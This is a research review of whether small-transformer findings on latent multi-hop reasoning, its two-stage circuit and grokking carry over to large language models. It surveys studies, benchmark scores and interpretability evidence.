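A claim that the small-model findings carry over to large models can mean several things. It may mean only that a large model can chain two facts without writing down the intermediate step, which researchers call latent reasoning. It may also mean that large models fail on the same kinds of chain as small ones, that they use the same two-stage circuit, or that they acquired that circuit by grokking. A good score on two-hop questions supports only the first claim. Testing the others requires knowing, respectively,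 which facts the model had practised in which hop, what happens inside it, and how its accuracy changed during training.

### Real facts in a small transformer

The most controlled step towards real text is to keep the small network and replace the artificial symbols with real names. Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) did this in *Grokking in the Wild* with 2WikiMultiHopQA, a collection of multi-step questions about Wikipedia facts. They trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer from scratch for up to 300,000 steps. The original data have only about one multi-step question for every two facts (φ = 0.5). On the comparison questions in these data, the network reached perfect training accuracy, but its OOD accuracy never rose late in training.

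Abramov and colleagues then used a language model to write more facts and questions. This raised φ to 8 for comparison questions, such as whether two places are in the same country, and to 6.25 for composition questions, which chain facts. The table gives accuracy for the best of three seeds.

| Question type | Original data, OOD | Added data, ID | Added data, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 59% | 100% | 96% |
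| Composition | 3% | 93% | 7% |

The abstract reports 95–100% accuracy on the benchmark, but among OOD questions, only comparison questions reach that accuracy. Wang and colleagues found the same overall pattern with artificial symbols, where comparison transferred to OOD facts but two-hop composition did not.

The paper is less clear about what the 7% measures. It formally defines an OOD question as one whose facts appear in training but never in a question that combines facts, which corresponds to Test-OO. But when describing the experiments, it calls OOD questions "entirely new combinations", which could include Test-II. The results fit the formal definition better. Under either definition, the paper gives no separate score for questions with only the second fact held out, so the experiment can't show which hop failed.

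The network may have used a shortcut on the comparison task. Some places have names like "Paris Louvre Museum", so it could infer the country from a word shared with other place names instead of using the stored fact. Also, at most 120 of the 1,000 comparison facts and 60 of the 8,000 comparison questions come from the original benchmark selection. When the facts were embedded in full Wikipedia-style paragraphs, the network learned more slowly and improved only modestly on out-of-distribution questions.

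Abramov and colleagues conclude that even false synthetic facts can strengthen reasoning circuits. Their main comparison is between data with and without the synthetic facts. Adding these facts also changes φ and the number of examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of false facts.

Their analysis of φ is useful beyond this dataset. In a large random graph with an average of b facts per entity, the number of n-hop chains per fact is at most about

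b^(n−1)

For two hops, φ therefore can't exceed about b, which is 20 in the standard artificial graph. A sparse knowledge base with two facts per entity would fall short of 3.6, the ratio that Abramov and colleagues treat as the minimum for slow generalisation. Real graphs can exceed this estimate if many of their facts lead to hubs, such as countries, that have many facts of their own.

### Fictional people described in sentences

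Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained a network on ordinary sentences while controlling which facts appeared together. They wrote biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday, plus a friend and an enemy. The training data included everyone's biography, but only one group of people also appeared in two-hop text, such as a statement of when someone's friend was born. Friends and enemies always belonged to the same group. They then fine-tuned the network on questions about three quarters of the people in the two-hop group.

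With the best mix of text formats, a GPT-2-style network correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about the remaining quarter, and a Llama-style network answered 78%. For people who had appeared only in biographies, two-hop accuracy was 1–2% in all nine formats. Forgetting can't explain this, because in one Llama-style run the network correctly answered 99% of single-fact questions about these people but only 1% of two-hop questions.

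This agrees with the finding that facts need practice in a chain, but both hops were unpractised, so it does not show that the second hop was the problem. The 76% may also overstate how well the network composes facts. The people in that test had appeared in two-hop text during pretraining, so the network may have been recalling answers it had read in another form. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the network learned associations for particular people instead of a reusable rule, and no network got more than 2% of three-hop questions right.

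The claim that exposure to two-hop text is necessary for latent reasoning holds for the networks studied, but not for transformers in general, because looped transformers can chain facts without such exposure.

### Teaching new facts to large models

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of invented facts. In each pair, one fact named a person's spouse and the other named the spouse's birth city. For 450 pairs, the training data included both facts and the two-hop question of where the person's spouse was born, answered both with and without written steps. For the other 243, it included only the two facts, each in 30 wordings.

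The models learned the individual facts and could usually chain them when they wrote out the steps. But when they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance on the 243 held-out pairs. Balesni and colleagues could measure the loss in only two of the models. In both, it was about as high for the correct answers as for randomly shuffled ones, so these models had not learned even a weak preference for the right city.

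These questions correspond to Test-OO, which ordinary small transformers fail even after grokking. The set-up also did little to favour a two-hop circuit. Each of the 450 pairs came with one two-hop question, so φ was 0.5. By the earlier count of stored facts, memorising 450 answers takes no more storage than a second copy of 450 second-hop facts. The two open models also trained for only one epoch, without weight decay. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed ratio may have put too little pressure on the models to learn two-hop reasoning.

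They tried to place the facts in the right order by training the first facts only in layers 0–12 of Llama 3 and the second facts only in layers 12–24, but accuracy stayed at chance. This seems to conflict with the layer explanation, since Zhang and colleagues repaired the second hop by training the upper layers on the missing facts. However, that repair used hidden states from two-hop questions, whereas Llama 3's upper layers learned each second fact from a question that named the spouse directly. Those layers may therefore have been unable to use the representation of the spouse produced by the first hop.

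Balesni and colleagues similarly propose that training on separate facts produces two representations of the spouse, one as an answer and one as the start of a lookup. They also note that if facts were stored at random depths, about half the pairs would be in the right order, so the wrong order alone can't explain accuracy at chance.

The models did better when one of the two facts was real. In 17 further experiments, Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 on about 20 invented facts each time, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language. They then asked questions that combined an invented fact with a real one from the model's earlier training, such as who created that language. The model could recall over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered roughly 20% of the combined questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps. If it could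 combine facts only when it could recall both, it succeeded on roughly 30% of the questions where that was possible.

This looks like success on Test-OI. Balesni and colleagues summarise the result as showing that one of the facts must be natural, but the invented fact was always the first hop. The second-hop account predicts a much lower score if the invented fact were the second hop. One could test this by teaching the model an invented fact about the programming language Scala, then asking for that fact about "the language that Martin Odersky created".

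### How tests of real facts rule out shortcuts

Latent two-hop accuracy also rose above zero when Balesni and colleagues put both invented facts in the same training document. They suggest this may let the model link the first person directly to the city. The same problem affects tests of real facts, because a language model may have read a page that mentions both the subject of a question and its answer.

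Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a dataset called SOCRATES to avoid this. A typical question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born. They applied four checks:

1. They chose combinations of relations that people rarely write about together, and removed questions in which the subject's name gives away the bridge entity.
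2. They removed questions whose subject and answer appeared in the same document anywhere in a collection of 4.8 billion documents. This collection stood in for the models' training data, most of which is not public.
3. They excluded a question if the model still gave the right answer when they removed the subject or the first relation.
4. They scored only questions for which the model knew both facts, and excluded answers that wrote out the intermediate step.

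Average scores were about three times as high on a similar dataset without these checks. In an older dataset of questions about celebrities, 85% of the subject-answer pairs appeared together in at least one document of a single public corpus.

On SOCRATES, GPT-4o answered 7.6% of the questions correctly without written steps and 92.8% with them. Without written steps, it scored 84.5% when the bridge entity was a country but only 5.7% when it was a year. Years are the bridge in 96% of the dataset and countries in only 166 of its 7,232 questions, so the 7.6% average mainly measures performance on years.

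Even when a test removes shortcuts, the model may have seen the tested facts used in the second hop during training. Ordinary text contains many phrases like "the capital of her native country", which could give a model practice in identifying a country and then recalling a fact about it. Yang and colleagues suggest that this exposure explains the high scores for countries, but they did not measure it. Success on real facts is good evidence of latent reasoning, but it may therefore be closer to success on Test-II than on Test-IO.

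### Current models answering at once

The 2024 scores are out of date. In January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions on a newer set of real facts without writing out its reasoning. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9%. Every model tested was at or near chance on four-hop questions. The questions combined facts that people rarely put together. One question was who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored below 5%.

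Gemini's scores were measured with filler (the numbers from 1 to 300) added after the question. Without it, the model had lower scores of 46% and 18%. Filler gives a transformer more token positions to compute in but no more layers, so unlike a written reasoning step, it can't restart a lookup in the lowest layer. The gain from filler suggests that the number of layers is not the only limit on latent reasoning.

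Recalling facts seems to be harder for these models than following a chain of them. Claude Opus 4.5 answered two- and three-hop questions perfectly when the prompt contained a table of possible facts for each hop and repeated the tables and the question. It did worse than Opus 4 when it had to recall the facts.

In September 2026, Subramani compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 questions that were mostly newly written. The models had to answer with their first token, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question. One family of questions asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of an inventor who has a capital city's airport named after him. The longer versions described the capital by its river, the river by a city on it, and the city as Einstein's birthplace.

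| Starting point of the question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. The estimate is rough because each percentage comes from 20 or 50 answers to a single question, so the gap between 70% and 62% could easily be chance. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a model that used only the end of the question could narrow the answer to about seven elements. Astra's 20% on the longest version is therefore not clearly better than guessing, although its higher scores are. Removing the river or city from the question, as Yang and colleagues do with the subjects of their questions, would show how much guessing contributes to the scores.

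Subramani suspects that Astra does better because it is a looped transformer, which gets several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. That would fit the small-model results. But Raschka treats Astra's architecture as partly rumour, and Subramani reports that OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence, not recurrence. Comparing Astra with Sol can't settle the question, since the models may also differ in size, data and training. A fair test would compare looped and ordinary models trained on the same data with the same amount of computation.

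### Looking for grokking in pretraining

None of these scores shows how the models acquired the ability. Wang and colleagues' network needed about 1,100 epochs to approach full accuracy on Test-II, while pretraining usually lasts about one epoch. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) argues that single-pass training calls for a new definition of grokking, since the loss may level off before the model has seen all its data. However, a single pass can include many statements of the same fact, so it does not rule out something like grokking on facts.

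The new definition is hard to test. Muckatira and colleagues object that *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* identifies grokking from the training loss alone, without a validation set. The paper also measures performance on other tasks after fine-tuning, so a late improvement may come partly from the fine-tuning.

Their own study of grammar splits items by exposure instead of using the usual split between training and test examples. For example, the test item contrasting "Raymond is selling this sketch" with "Raymond is selling this sketches" counts as exposed if "this sketch" or "this sketches" appears word for word in the training text. In models trained for 2,000 steps, accuracy reached 80% on unexposed items between 100 and 900 steps later than on exposed ones.

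This split differs from a true held-out set in several ways:

- The model never trains on the test task, and exposure to a phrase does not mean that it has fitted the item.
- An unexposed item may use a grammatical rule that the model has seen many times with other words.
- An item counts as exposed if its phrase appears at any time during the 2,000 steps, even after the model has started to answer correctly.

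The choice of grammatical patterns also favours finding a delay. Six patterns passed the first rounds of selection, but Muckatira and colleagues excluded the one that showed no delay from their main analysis. The study shows that models learn familiar phrases sooner than unfamiliar ones, which is a much weaker result than a switch from a memorising circuit to a generalising one.

Yang and colleagues studied more directly when two-hop reasoning emerges during training. They tested 557 checkpoints of OLMo 7B, an open language model whose training data are public, so they could confirm that the subject and answer of each question never appeared in the same training sequence. Of 110 suitable questions for which the model knew both facts at some point, it answered 13 correctly at some point. In 12 of these, it learned the single facts first and the two-hop answer later. Any model that combines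 facts would be expected to learn in this order, whether or not it groks, and 13 questions are too few to show a common transition.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that latent two-hop reasoning also emerges late as models and datasets grow. On a task about people's birth years, most models stayed near random guessing. Only ordinary transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage. Every model scored at least 99% on the single-hop version. Grokking is a delay within one run, whereas this success appears only in the largest runs, and a larger model could reach it without any sudden change.

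### Whether large models use the same circuit

The evidence from inside language models is strongest for two-hop questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* studied questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, using Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into another prompt and checks which entity the model then names. On average, the bridge entity first became readable at about layer 5, at the position of the question's subject, and the answer at about layer 10, at the last position. This order matches the small-model circuit, but the model may not use an entity just because it can be read from a hidden state.

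The order did not hold on longer chains. The paper proposes that early layers retrieve many related facts at once and later layers select the relevant ones. A direct link between the subject and the answer could also make the answer readable early. Neither would require the model to look up one fact after another.

Interventions provide better evidence that layer order matters. *Layer-Order Inversion* cites earlier work by Biran and colleagues, who improved multi-hop answers by copying hidden states from later layers into earlier ones. The model then has another chance to look up the second fact, as it does with looping. Balesni and colleagues cite an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues, who found some circuits that perform two-hop reasoning and others that take shortcuts. A large model may therefore have several ways to answer the same question, whereas Wang and colleagues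 found one main circuit in their grokked network.

These results make it reasonable to use the small-model circuit as a hypothesis about large models, but none of them links such a circuit in a large model to grokking. To test for that link, researchers could take an open model with public training data and many saved checkpoints, and find facts that appear directly in the data but never as a second hop. At each checkpoint, they could test these facts in each hop and swap bridge entities between questions. If the model had grokked, it would answer the two-hop questions in its training data correctly long before it could answer new ones, and swapping the bridge entity would start to change its answers only when it started to answer new questions correctly.
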